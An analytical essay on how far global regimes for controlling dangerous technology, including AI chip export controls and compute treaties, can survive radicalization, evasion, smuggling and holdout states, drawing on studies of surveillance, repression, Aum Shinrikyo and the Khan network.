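The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, warns against treating Bostrom's apocalyptic residual as a fixed list of people. He suggests that a significant fraction of its members join because of totalitarianism, which includes both the practices of repressive governments and the ideologies behind them.

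He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, she sees Red Guards beat her father to death. The authorities brand her a traitor and send her to a labour brigade, and the army later recruits her to work at a secret radio base. There she receives a message from another planet with a warning that humanity should not reply. She replies anyway and invites an invasion.

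Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which growing surveillance and policing slowly make a society totalitarian, which radicalizes more people and increases the danger surveillance was meant to reduce. He proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, to steer research away from the worst ones, and working harder to limit totalitarianism and deradicalize people. But he offers these ideas as additions to Bostrom's policies, and accepts that an unlucky world might need something like the High-tech Panopticon.

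A novel can illustrate how this might happen, but it isn't evidence that it does. Ćirković cites scholars of totalitarianism but doesn't name a real person whom totalitarianism turned against humanity as a whole. Even in the novel, Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism.

The evidence from real cases is mixed. Ayman al-Zawahiri, later bin Laden's deputy, was tortured in an Egyptian prison in the 1980s and, by many accounts, came out more extreme. But he had joined an underground cell as a teenager, long before his arrest. Aum Shinrikyo, the apocalyptic sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, grew up in democratic Japan. And torture and murder, which hardened al-Zawahiri and the fictional Ye, are very different from surveillance by street cameras.

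### Could a reliable system tolerate more enemies?

Bostrom could accept the Ye Wenjie effect and reply that a sufficiently reliable system would still reduce the risk even if it made more enemies. If a regime stops 99% of attempts and the remaining attacks are no more damaging than before, attempts would have to increase a hundredfold to cancel the benefit. His reasoning about the size of the residual also supports this reply. If halving the residual would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, doubling it should add only a similarly small amount. By the same reasoning, Ćirković's deradicalization looks less useful, because shrinking the residual would reduce the risk only slightly.

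This reply assumes that the regime stays just as reliable when it has more opponents. Many opponents who would never hurt anyone could still make it less reliable, for instance by not reporting a suspicious neighbour or by leaving a fault unrepaired. If attempts rose tenfold and the share that succeeded rose from 1% to 5%, there would be 50 times as many successful attacks as the designers expected, but still only half as many as with no regime.

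The problem could be worse while a surveillance system is being built, because a half-built system may cause as much resentment as a finished one while catching far fewer people. Bostrom's proposal to build the system early and keep it mostly on standby would help if people resented an idle system less. But they may react to what they think the system can do, even if nobody is using it that way.

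### What Instagram users did when China blocked it

China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong. One study counted Instagram posts tagged with a location in mainland China. After the block, these could come only from people who had got past the Great Firewall. The daily number of users in the sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so the block stopped almost half of them. The other 53% were an estimated 8 to 16 million people.

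Instagram users who got past the firewall could also reach everything else it blocked. Twitter had been blocked since 2009, but on the day of the Instagram block the number of new accounts from mainland China rose by more than 600%. The newcomers were much less international than established users, and nearly 80% of the accounts they first followed belonged to entertainers or athletes. They hardly mentioned Hong Kong's politics on their first day, but by the second they mentioned it about as often as other users did. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also jumped, including views of pages about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, which people who had evaded censorship for years had probably already read about.

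The researchers call this a gateway effect. It comes from habit and doesn't require anger about censorship or interest in politics. They expect it mainly when a ban is sudden, good substitutes are lacking and punishment is unlikely. Most of the students to whom Chen and Yang gave free access made little or no use of it, but those students hadn't recently lost something they used every day.

Some of the political effect lasted. Among Twitter users who discussed the dissident Liu Xiaobo when he died in 2017, about three times as many had joined in the week after the block as normal sign-up rates would predict. But sign-ups had risen about sixfold, so the users who joined that week were still less political than average. Within a few months of the block, the government had made the firewall harder to get past.

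A technology regime could have the same problem. If governments suddenly banned a popular AI model, millions of harmless users might learn where to find illicit copies and come across more dangerous software there. Phasing in the ban and offering a good legal substitute would probably reduce this risk. But the Instagram study measured evasion and interest in forbidden subjects, so it doesn't show whether anyone became more willing to protest or use violence.

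### Facial recognition and protest in China

Surveillance can also reduce open resistance. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of about 3 million government contracts, including 28,023 between public-security agencies and facial-recognition companies. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

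Police buy more of this technology after unrest, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to take to the streets but doesn't depend on police purchases. They used a statistical procedure to find which combinations of 18 weather measures and unrest elsewhere in China that day best predicted local unrest. They then checked whether the same conditions led to less unrest where police already had more AI.

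Favourable weather brought less additional unrest to cities whose police had bought more AI. Suppose such weather would normally bring eight extra incidents to a city. If the city's police had bought one standard deviation more AI than average, a substantial but not extraordinary amount, the weather would bring about six. With a similarly large combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras, it would bring about four. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest. Nor did AI bought by other public bodies such as hospitals and schools, which makes it less likely that the result arose because places with more AI were richer or better governed.

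Only the weather was effectively random, not the purchases, and the main result is only weakly significant in the simplest version of the analysis. Even so, the study is good evidence against the idea that more surveillance must lead to more protest. It is much weaker evidence about how people felt, because if they stayed at home because the police could recognize them, unrest would fall even if their anger grew. The study also doesn't measure terrorism, and a regime worried about the apocalyptic residual would care far more about a few people planning in secret than about a crowd outside a town hall.

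### London's broken cameras

London extended its Ultra Low Emission Zone (ULEZ) to the whole city in August 2023. Drivers of more polluting vehicles have to pay £12.50 a day, which the city enforces using cameras that read number plates. Some opponents, who became known as Blade Runners, began destroying the cameras. According to BBC's *Ulez*, police recorded 987 camera crimes from April to October 2023 (767 cases of damage and 220 thefts) but had made only five arrests. The monthly total peaked at 285 in September.

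City AM's *ULEZ camera vandalism ‘will not stop’ London expansion* reported that Transport for London (TfL), which runs the scheme, had said vandalism would not stop the expansion. The expansion went ahead, and by April 2024 TfL had more than 3,700 cameras in place, according to a letter reproduced in the First-tier Tribunal's *Mark Steele v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2025). That is about one recorded crime for every four cameras, though vandals probably hit some cameras more than once.

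Most drivers complied anyway. The Greater London Authority's *London-wide Ultra Low Emission Zone* (2024) reports that the share of vehicles meeting the standard rose from 91.6% in June 2023 to 96.2% after six months. Transport for London's *London-wide ULEZ One Year Report* puts it at about 97%. Some owners would have replaced their old cars without the charge, and the figures leave out vehicles the cameras failed to record. But one broken camera makes little difference to a driver who passes several others on the way to work.

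The remaining defiance was concentrated in a small group. Drivers with at least four unpaid penalties owed 94% of the outstanding debt from penalties issued in the UK, according to Highways News's *TfL continues clampdown on persistent ULEZ penalty charge evaders*. Outsiders can't easily work out what the system cost to run, because the Information Commissioner's Office's *Decision notice* (2025) allowed TfL to withhold its camera hardware costs, partly for public safety reasons.

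One opponent went much further and blew up a camera on a residential street in south-east London in December 2023. The explosion damaged cars and homes, including a child's bedroom, but injured nobody. In October 2026 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison and found that the crime had a "terrorism connection", according to the Metropolitan Police's *Man jailed for 15 years over ULEZ camera explosion* (2026). Other cameras had recorded his journey, and prosecutors used the video to identify him, which helped to convict him (the Crown Prosecution Service's *Man who destroyed ULEZ camera with explosive device is convicted*).

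His case shows that resistance to a camera scheme can turn violent, but it was one bombing, compared with nearly a thousand lesser crimes. It is also hard to say how much of the anger was about surveillance. Many people objected to the £12.50 charge and might have been just as angry if it had been enforced without cameras.

Daily Baltic's *UK group damages hundreds of smart traffic lights* (2026) reports that the Blade Runners have since attacked traffic-light sensors, which detect moving people and vehicles but don't photograph faces or number plates. The attackers' claims about surveillance and health are unproven, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Conspiracy Theorists Cut Traffic Scanner Wires Over 'Surveillance' Fears* (2026). Explaining what the devices do may not persuade many opponents. The man whose appeal the First-tier Tribunal dismissed in October 2025 believed that ULEZ cameras contained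 battlefield technology for mass surveillance. When TfL told him they didn't and directed him to its published privacy assessment, he concluded that TfL was lying. Nielsen's mathematical guarantees would probably not have reassured him either.

### When cameras do come down

In the United States, opposition to licence-plate readers has centred on Flock Safety, a company with tens of thousands of cameras and more than 5,000 police agencies as customers. In 2025 journalists reported that local officers had searched its network to help federal immigration agents, and that a Texas officer had used it to look for a woman who had had an abortion. Between the start of 2025 and February 2026, at least 30 towns and cities cancelled their contracts or switched off their cameras. Vandals also destroyed cameras in several states, and police in Virginia charged one man with destroying 13 of them.

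The 30 places were fewer than 1% of Flock's customers, so the national network survived. Some cities also replaced Flock with a competitor. But a council that voted to end its contract could shut down the whole local system, which was more than the vandals achieved.

Something similar had happened in Birmingham, England, in 2010. Police had put up about 200 cameras, some hidden, around largely Muslim neighbourhoods. Residents protested when they learned that counter-terrorism money had paid for the project. The police covered the cameras with bags and took them down the following year without ever switching them on.

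These systems came down because local people could put pressure on whoever controlled them. A worldwide regime that no city or country could leave would take away that option. Some people who now go to council meetings might then give up, and others might turn to sabotage. We can't tell from the American and British cases how many would do each, because opponents there had a legal way to win.

### Does harsh repression increase violence?

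Research on war gives better evidence about violence, but it concerns force much harsher than surveillance. Indiscriminate repression punishes people for where they live or who they resemble, whatever they have done. Staying out of a rebellion then offers little protection, so joining may seem no more dangerous. But repression can also weaken a rebellion by killing rebels, frightening their helpers or turning villagers against it.

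During the Vietnam War, American planners used computer-generated security scores for villages when deciding where to bomb. Rounding sometimes gave different scores to villages that were almost identical. The economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin compared such villages and found that bombing increased communist insurgent activity.

The political scientist Jason Lyall found the opposite in Chechnya. In the months after Russian artillery shelled some villages with little regard for whether rebels were there, insurgent attacks fell in those villages compared with similar, unshelled ones. Either the rebels lost the ability to operate there or the residents stopped helping them, and it is hard to tell which from the attack records. The records also don't measure how the shelling will affect the attitudes of survivors' children toward Russia decades later.

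The economists Efraim Benmelech, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor found that suicide attacks fell after Israel demolished the homes of Palestinians involved in such attacks, but rose after it demolished Palestinian homes because of their location. The first policy also punished relatives who may have done nothing, but it gave a potential attacker a reason to hold back, whereas under the second his family could lose its home whatever he did.

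Bad information can make repression indiscriminate even when the authorities intend to be selective. In August 1971 British soldiers in Northern Ireland arrested hundreds of suspected republicans, many of whom were interned without trial. The soldiers' lists were badly out of date, so they picked up many people who had no current connection with the IRA and missed many who did. Violence rose sharply, and nearly 500 people died in 1972, the worst year of the conflict. Internment wasn't the only cause. In January 1972 British soldiers shot dead 13 unarmed people at a civil-rights march, which also brought the IRA many recruits.

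Better surveillance could therefore reduce violence by helping the police to arrest the right people and leave everyone else alone. Its success worldwide would depend on the error rate. If a system found all of the roughly 8,000 members of the apocalyptic residual but also wrongly flagged one person in 10,000, it would flag 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for every real threat. Polite questioning by an officer would probably make few of them dangerous, but years in prison without trial might make many more of them so.

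### What nobody has measured

None of these studies of war shows whether surveillance by itself radicalizes people. Their subjects had lived through bombing or shelling, or seen soldiers destroy their homes. The American drone campaign in Pakistan combined constant surveillance with killing, so its effects can't be attributed to surveillance alone either.

East Germany comes closer. Its secret police, the Stasi, recruited many more informers in some districts than in others. The economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared places on either side of district borders. Years after the Stasi had gone, people in the more heavily watched places trusted others less and took less part in politics. Surveillance seems to have made them withdraw, which may help a government avoid protests but could also deprive it of tips from the public. But the Stasi also imprisoned people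 and ruined careers, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of surveillance.

Researchers could run a better test if a government introduced cameras in randomly chosen districts first and kept its policy on arrests the same everywhere. They could then track evasion, vandalism, tips to the police and attitudes to violence for several years. Interviews with convicted terrorists could help explain their motives, although they may exaggerate how badly the state treated them.

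Even a very large experiment would struggle to detect a change in the size of the apocalyptic residual. If one person in a million belongs to it, a survey of 100,000 people would probably not include any members, and a member who took part would have good reason to lie. Surveillance could double the group's size without noticeably changing the results. Researchers would have to rely on more common signs, such as support for political violence, without knowing how closely these are related to a wish to destroy civilization.

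## How much evasion could a global regime survive?

Nobody can count the apocalyptic residual, but we can guess its size and work out how reliable a control regime would then have to be.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If one in a million belongs to the residual, there are 8,200 potential attackers. Assume that each makes one attempt, that every attempt would succeed if nobody stopped it, and that the attempts are independent, so one attacker's success doesn't change another's chances. If N people try and a share p of them get through, then:

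Expected number of successes = N × p

Chance of no success = (1 − p)^N

A regime that stops 99% of attempts would let 82 through. To expect fewer than one success, it has to stop more than about 99.988%. At that level, there is still a 63% chance that at least one attempt succeeds. For a 90% chance of no successes, the regime has to stop about 99.9987% of attempts, or miss only one in 78,000.

These requirements change a lot with the size of the residual and the skill of its members.

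| Potential attackers | Competent attempts | Interception needed to expect fewer than one success | Interception needed for a 90% chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person in a million, all competent | 8,200 | 99.988% | 99.9987% |
| Ten people in a million, all competent | 82,000 | 99.9988% | 99.99987% |
| One in a million, of whom 1% are competent | 82 | 98.8% | 99.87% |
| One in a million, of whom 0.1% are competent | About 8 | 88% | 98.7% |

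The last two rows assume that competent attackers are no harder to catch than the others, which is unlikely. If a regime stopped 99.99% of incompetent attackers but only 95% of 82 competent ones, it would stop 99.94% of attackers overall, but it should still expect about four catastrophic attacks.

Engineers often achieve very high reliability by combining several independent checks. Three checks that each miss 5% of attempts would together miss 0.0125%, which almost meets the 99.988% target. But this works only if getting past one check doesn't help an attacker get past the others. If 1% of attackers can exploit a flaw that all three share, such as a corrupt official with access to everything, at least 82 will get through, and adding a fourth check with the same flaw wouldn't stop them.

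For a given average leakage, a regime is safer if its failures happen all at once, because when one success is fatal, thousands more hardly matter. A regime that misses one attempt in 8,200 at random will probably suffer a disaster. If it instead stopped every attempt except for a one-in-8,200 chance of collapsing completely, its average leakage would be the same, but it would almost certainly avoid disaster. A central system is unlikely to be that stable, though. If there is a 10% chance that a coup, a war or a software fault disables it while attackers are ready, the chance of avoiding disaster can't exceed 90%, however good the sensors are.

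### Finding one attacker among 180,000 alarms

If a global system wrongly flags one person in 100,000 each day, it raises 82,000 false alarms. About 850 officers could check them at five minutes each, so staffing would be easy.

Keeping those officers alert would be much harder. If the 8,200 attempts were spread over 50 years, there would be about one every two days, and one real alarm for every 180,000 false ones. An officer who checked 96 alarms a shift and worked 220 shifts a year would meet a real attacker about once in nine years. He would have to recognize that attacker almost without fail, after years of false alarms set off by harmless people such as farmers and chemistry students. Israeli officers were watching Hamas, a known enemy, in much easier conditions, and they still dismissed accurate warnings.

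The system would also wrongly flag about a quarter of all people at least once in an 80-year life. If police detained even one in a hundred of the people flagged, they would detain about 300,000 innocent people a year.

### When one success is too many

If each successful attack killed 1,000 people, stopping 99% of 8,200 attacks would reduce deaths from 8.2 million to 82,000. But if a single successful attack could end civilization, stopping 99% would hardly lower the chance of civilization eventually ending, because 82 attacks would still succeed.

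But it would change when the disaster happened. With the attempts spread evenly over 50 years, there would be 164 a year.

| Share of attempts stopped | Average wait for the first success |
|---|---|
| None | 2 days |
| 99% | 7 months |
| 99.9% | 6 years |
| 99.99% | 61 years |

A regime far below the 99.9987% target could therefore still save civilization if it delayed a successful attack by several years and people used that time to prepare defences. If only 1% of attackers were competent, stopping 99% of them would make the average wait 61 years instead of seven months.

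Regimes are also better at preventing harms that take a long time to prepare. If police have a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret project, a two-year project has only an 8% chance of staying secret, while a one-month project has a 90% chance. Police therefore have many more chances to discover a weapon that needs a factory and a payroll than one that a single person can make in a few days.

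### Why Aum Shinrikyo killed so few people

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, fit Bostrom's description of the residual better than almost any other group. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, prophesied an apocalyptic war and wanted his followers to help bring it about. The sect had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and assets often estimated at around $1 billion. The police were wary of investigating a religious organization and largely left it alone for years.

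Even so, Aum's biological weapons failed. The group tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, but as far as anyone knows these attacks killed nobody, and its anthrax was a harmless strain. Its nerve gas killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in 1995, which was still far short of what Asahara wanted.

The threat of police raids helped to provoke Aum's attack on the subway, but earlier exposure probably made the attack less deadly. On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of nerve gas near one of Aum's sites, and the group hurriedly destroyed most of its supply. In March it learned that the police were planning raids, so it made a new, impure batch and attacked the subway to disrupt the raids.

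Aum had the motive, the money and several years to operate almost freely, and mainly lacked skill. Its failure suggests that in the 1990s the bottom rows of the first table were more realistic than the top ones, but it is only one group, and a slightly more capable one might have killed thousands. If AI gave ten times as many attackers the necessary skill, a regime could tolerate missing only a tenth as large a share of their attempts.

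### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a company involved in enriching uranium. He took centrifuge designs home and helped Pakistan build a nuclear bomb. From the late 1980s, he and his partners in several countries sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received a bomb design. Export controls and inspections failed to stop this trade for well over a decade.

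But the buyers had trouble using what they bought. Iran obtained its first centrifuge designs in 1987 and didn't announce that it had enriched uranium until 2006. Libya never got an enrichment plant working. In October 2003 Western authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and two months later the country agreed to give up its programme. North Korea did get the bomb, though its early weapons programme relied on plutonium from its own reactor.

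In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today. Controls are only part of the reason, because many countries that could have built a bomb didn't want one or relied on American protection. Still, even though the regime leaked badly, it made proliferation slower and more expensive.

The nuclear control regime had advantages that a regime against engineered viruses would lack. An enrichment plant takes years to build, and other governments can bargain with its owner. If a state still builds a bomb, they can deter it from using the weapon. They might have no chance to bargain with or deter a few people who have a deadly virus.

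### Smuggled AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought as much computing power into China as 660,000 H100s, a widely used chip made by the American company Nvidia. It gives a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

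Epoch AI, a research organization, averaged two estimates of the number of smuggled chips. The first started from indictments and news investigations, which together describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Epoch allowed for false allegations and assumed that about a quarter of smuggling becomes public, a guess based partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second estimate, about 700,000, multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each probably sold. It built on work by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which had found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS 2025).

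Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The gap fits the other evidence of smuggling, but it doesn't prove that the servers missing from Malaysia's records contained banned chips.

American enforcement became more aggressive in 2026. In March, prosecutors charged three men, two of whom worked for an American server manufacturer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a South-East Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the men's direction, and at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in 2025. The department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More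 Than $300 Million* (2026) announced another large case in October.

In December prosecutors added a Chinese citizen to the March case and alleged that some of the servers were for Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). If the allegation is true, Epoch AI's tally of known cases may include some chips twice, because it counted Megaspeed separately.

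Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks stopping all chip smuggling would be impossible. He told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that the aim is to disrupt large smuggling rings. His team found that checking the location of exported chips electronically would be more cost-effective than physical inspections. Electronic checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but he thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter.

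Congress may soon require such checks. The annual defence bill introduced in December includes language from the Chip Security Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). Rehman points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the version a House committee passed in March gave officials a year to impose the requirement and didn't mandate random inspections.

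Whether the smuggling of 660,000 H100-equivalents means that the controls have failed depends on what the controls are for. If the United States mainly wants to stay ahead of China in total compute, it can tolerate this much smuggling. Even with the smuggled chips, China had only about 9% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's figures. But 660,000 H100-equivalents is also about as much compute as xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time. Smuggling on that scale could defeat a treaty meant to prevent even one dangerous training run, if somebody gathered enough of the chips in one place. Most evidence suggests that the Chinese market has many sellers and buyers, which makes gathering the chips harder but not impossible.

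The leakage has also grown, partly because tighter controls gave people more reason to smuggle. Epoch AI's central estimate tripled from about 160,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the grey market is growing faster than the system meant to contain it, and that people will get round any single point of control.

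### Finding chips that nobody has declared

An AI treaty could go further than export controls by requiring governments to account for every powerful AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the job into three tasks:

- Prevent escape, by making sure that nobody uses a monitored data centre to break the rules.
- Prevent uncontrolled acquisition, by making sure that new chips go only to monitored data centres.
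- Detect hidden capacity, by finding existing chips that their owners haven't declared.

They then ask what happens as the compute threshold falls, which it would have to do as training methods improve.

Preventing escape stays manageable because inspectors know where the chips are, can watch each site, and can cut its power as a last resort. A lower threshold means more sites and higher costs, but it doesn't make each site harder to watch. New chips are also relatively easy to track, because the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all of those chips. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

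Hidden chips are a harder problem. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of the rest, but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be.

Satellites can reliably find data centres with enough power for about 10,000 H100s. There are probably between 335 and 1,325 data centres that large. Smaller ones are harder to tell from ordinary buildings, and there are many more to check. Researchers estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres could power at least 100 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an owner could hide even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They write that without a way to find hidden facilities, a regime would monitor only the compute that actors choose to show.

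The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities. But the analysis is optimistic in leaving out consumer chips and assuming that governments cooperate fully in tracking and inspections. It also doesn't consider how the United States and China would check each other's work. The smuggling figures show that governments are far from tracking every chip now.

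Some of the technology isn't ready either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 proposed mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips, are the least developed. These might take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough. Existing American and European rules have relied on developers to report their own compute.

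### Why the problem shifts towards small groups

Suppose the number of chips needed for a dangerous ability halves every year. If it takes 100,000 chips today, it will take about 10,000 in just over three years and about 100 in ten. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs billions of dollars, so only governments and large companies can build one. A hundred chips cost a few million, which a group as rich as Aum could easily afford. The yearly halving is only an illustration, but any steady fall eventually has the same result.

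A treaty could therefore face a few large opponents at first and many small ones later. Governments can bargain with a rival state, threaten it and watch its data centres from space, but they may not know that a small group exists.

Downloadable models make this happen sooner because someone else has already paid for the training. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that such models increase the danger from terrorists. A limit on training does not restrict a model that is already public, so leakage for that model is effectively 100%.

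A regime would then have to stop the model's users at some later step. Hendrycks and colleagues mention companies that make DNA to order and check whether a customer has asked for part of a known pathogen. Someone with excellent advice from an AI model still needs materials and equipment. But Aum had laboratories, and a capable model might provide the skill its members lacked. Written advice can still be difficult to follow in a laboratory, so a model that can explain a lot of biology won't necessarily make every extremist competent.

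### What treaty proposals assume about evasion

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI treaties or their enforcement, four of which set numerical limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), proposes a "pause button" that would stop large training runs through controls on chips. Aaron Scher and colleagues have drafted a much stricter treaty to prevent superintelligence. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, would allow larger training runs but require licences for many of them.

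The table gives computing speeds as approximate numbers of H100s, each of which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Proposal | Largest training run allowed (operations) | Size at which a cluster needs monitoring or a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Not specified |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | About 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | About 1,000 H100s |

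All three cluster sizes are well below the 10,000 chips that satellites can reliably find. These proposals therefore depend on most owners declaring their chips, and on informants or records to reveal the rest. Miotti would also ban clusters above roughly 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre those above roughly 100,000. Satellites could help enforce both bans. Scher's limit on training is much harder to police, since about 1,000 H100s could reach it in a month, so his draft includes many ways of looking for hidden chips, such as satellites, electricity records and whistleblower protections.

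In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, neither Aguirre's proposal nor that of Al Ramiah and colleagues is listed as having measures for finding hidden chips. The second relies more on limits built into the chips, which would do little about older chips that lack them. It does allow for progress in training methods, by having experts lower the threshold when a model reaches a given level of ability with less compute than before. It explains what a pause would require without assuming that governments are willing to impose one.

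Ansari thinks that AI treaties should aim to make tampering detectable, not impossible. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities for the United Nations, uses seals and cameras in a similar way. They don't physically stop a state from diverting uranium, but they can reveal a diversion early enough for other states to respond. This standard is sensible for a government that would need months to train a forbidden model, but much less useful against a small group that could finish before anyone responded.

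### States that refuse to join

A small gap in membership could defeat even a regime that caught every potential attacker inside its borders. If one person in a million belongs to the residual, a country of a million people contains one potential attacker on average. To expect fewer than one successful attack, the regime could leave out countries with fewer than a million people in total, about the population of Fiji. For a 90% chance of no successful attack, it could leave out only about 105,000 people.

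This assumes that governments outside the regime do nothing to stop attackers, which is too pessimistic, because their leaders would usually want to survive too. North Korea might refuse to let foreigners monitor its people, but it already watches them very closely. A weak government that wanted to join but couldn't police its own territory might be more dangerous in this respect, especially if attackers from elsewhere moved there.

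For AI chips, the most important holdout is China, the country the controls target. Selling smuggled Nvidia chips is legal there, so Chinese authorities have little reason to help the United States find them. If China joined a treaty it considered in its interest, its police could shut down much of the market. Today's smuggling may therefore be a poor guide to leakage under such a treaty. But other members would still have to worry that the Chinese government was hiding chips, and China would have the same worry about the United States.

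States can also shelter evaders while cooperating in other ways. Khan confessed on television in 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him directly. The United States wanted Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and didn't force the issue.

Military force has a poor record as a remedy. The United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001 after the Taliban refused to hand over bin Laden, and the Taliban returned to power 20 years later. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq because they believed it had forbidden weapons programmes. The programmes did not exist, and the war killed well over 100,000 people. A global regime that used force against suspected violators would risk more such mistakes, possibly against states with nuclear weapons.

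Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence that doesn't require every state to join a treaty. If one state tried to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, by bombing its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already roughly describes relations between the leading AI powers. The threat is most credible against huge data centres that rivals can find. It would do little about a small hidden facility, which is partly why they want separate measures to keep chips and models away from terrorists. The threat could also start a war if a state misjudged what its rival was building or how it would respond.

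Persuasion has sometimes worked. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West and an end to sanctions. But in 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, whom the rebels then killed. North Korea has since cited Libya as a reason to keep its own weapons. Future holdouts may want strong guarantees before they give up something that protects them.
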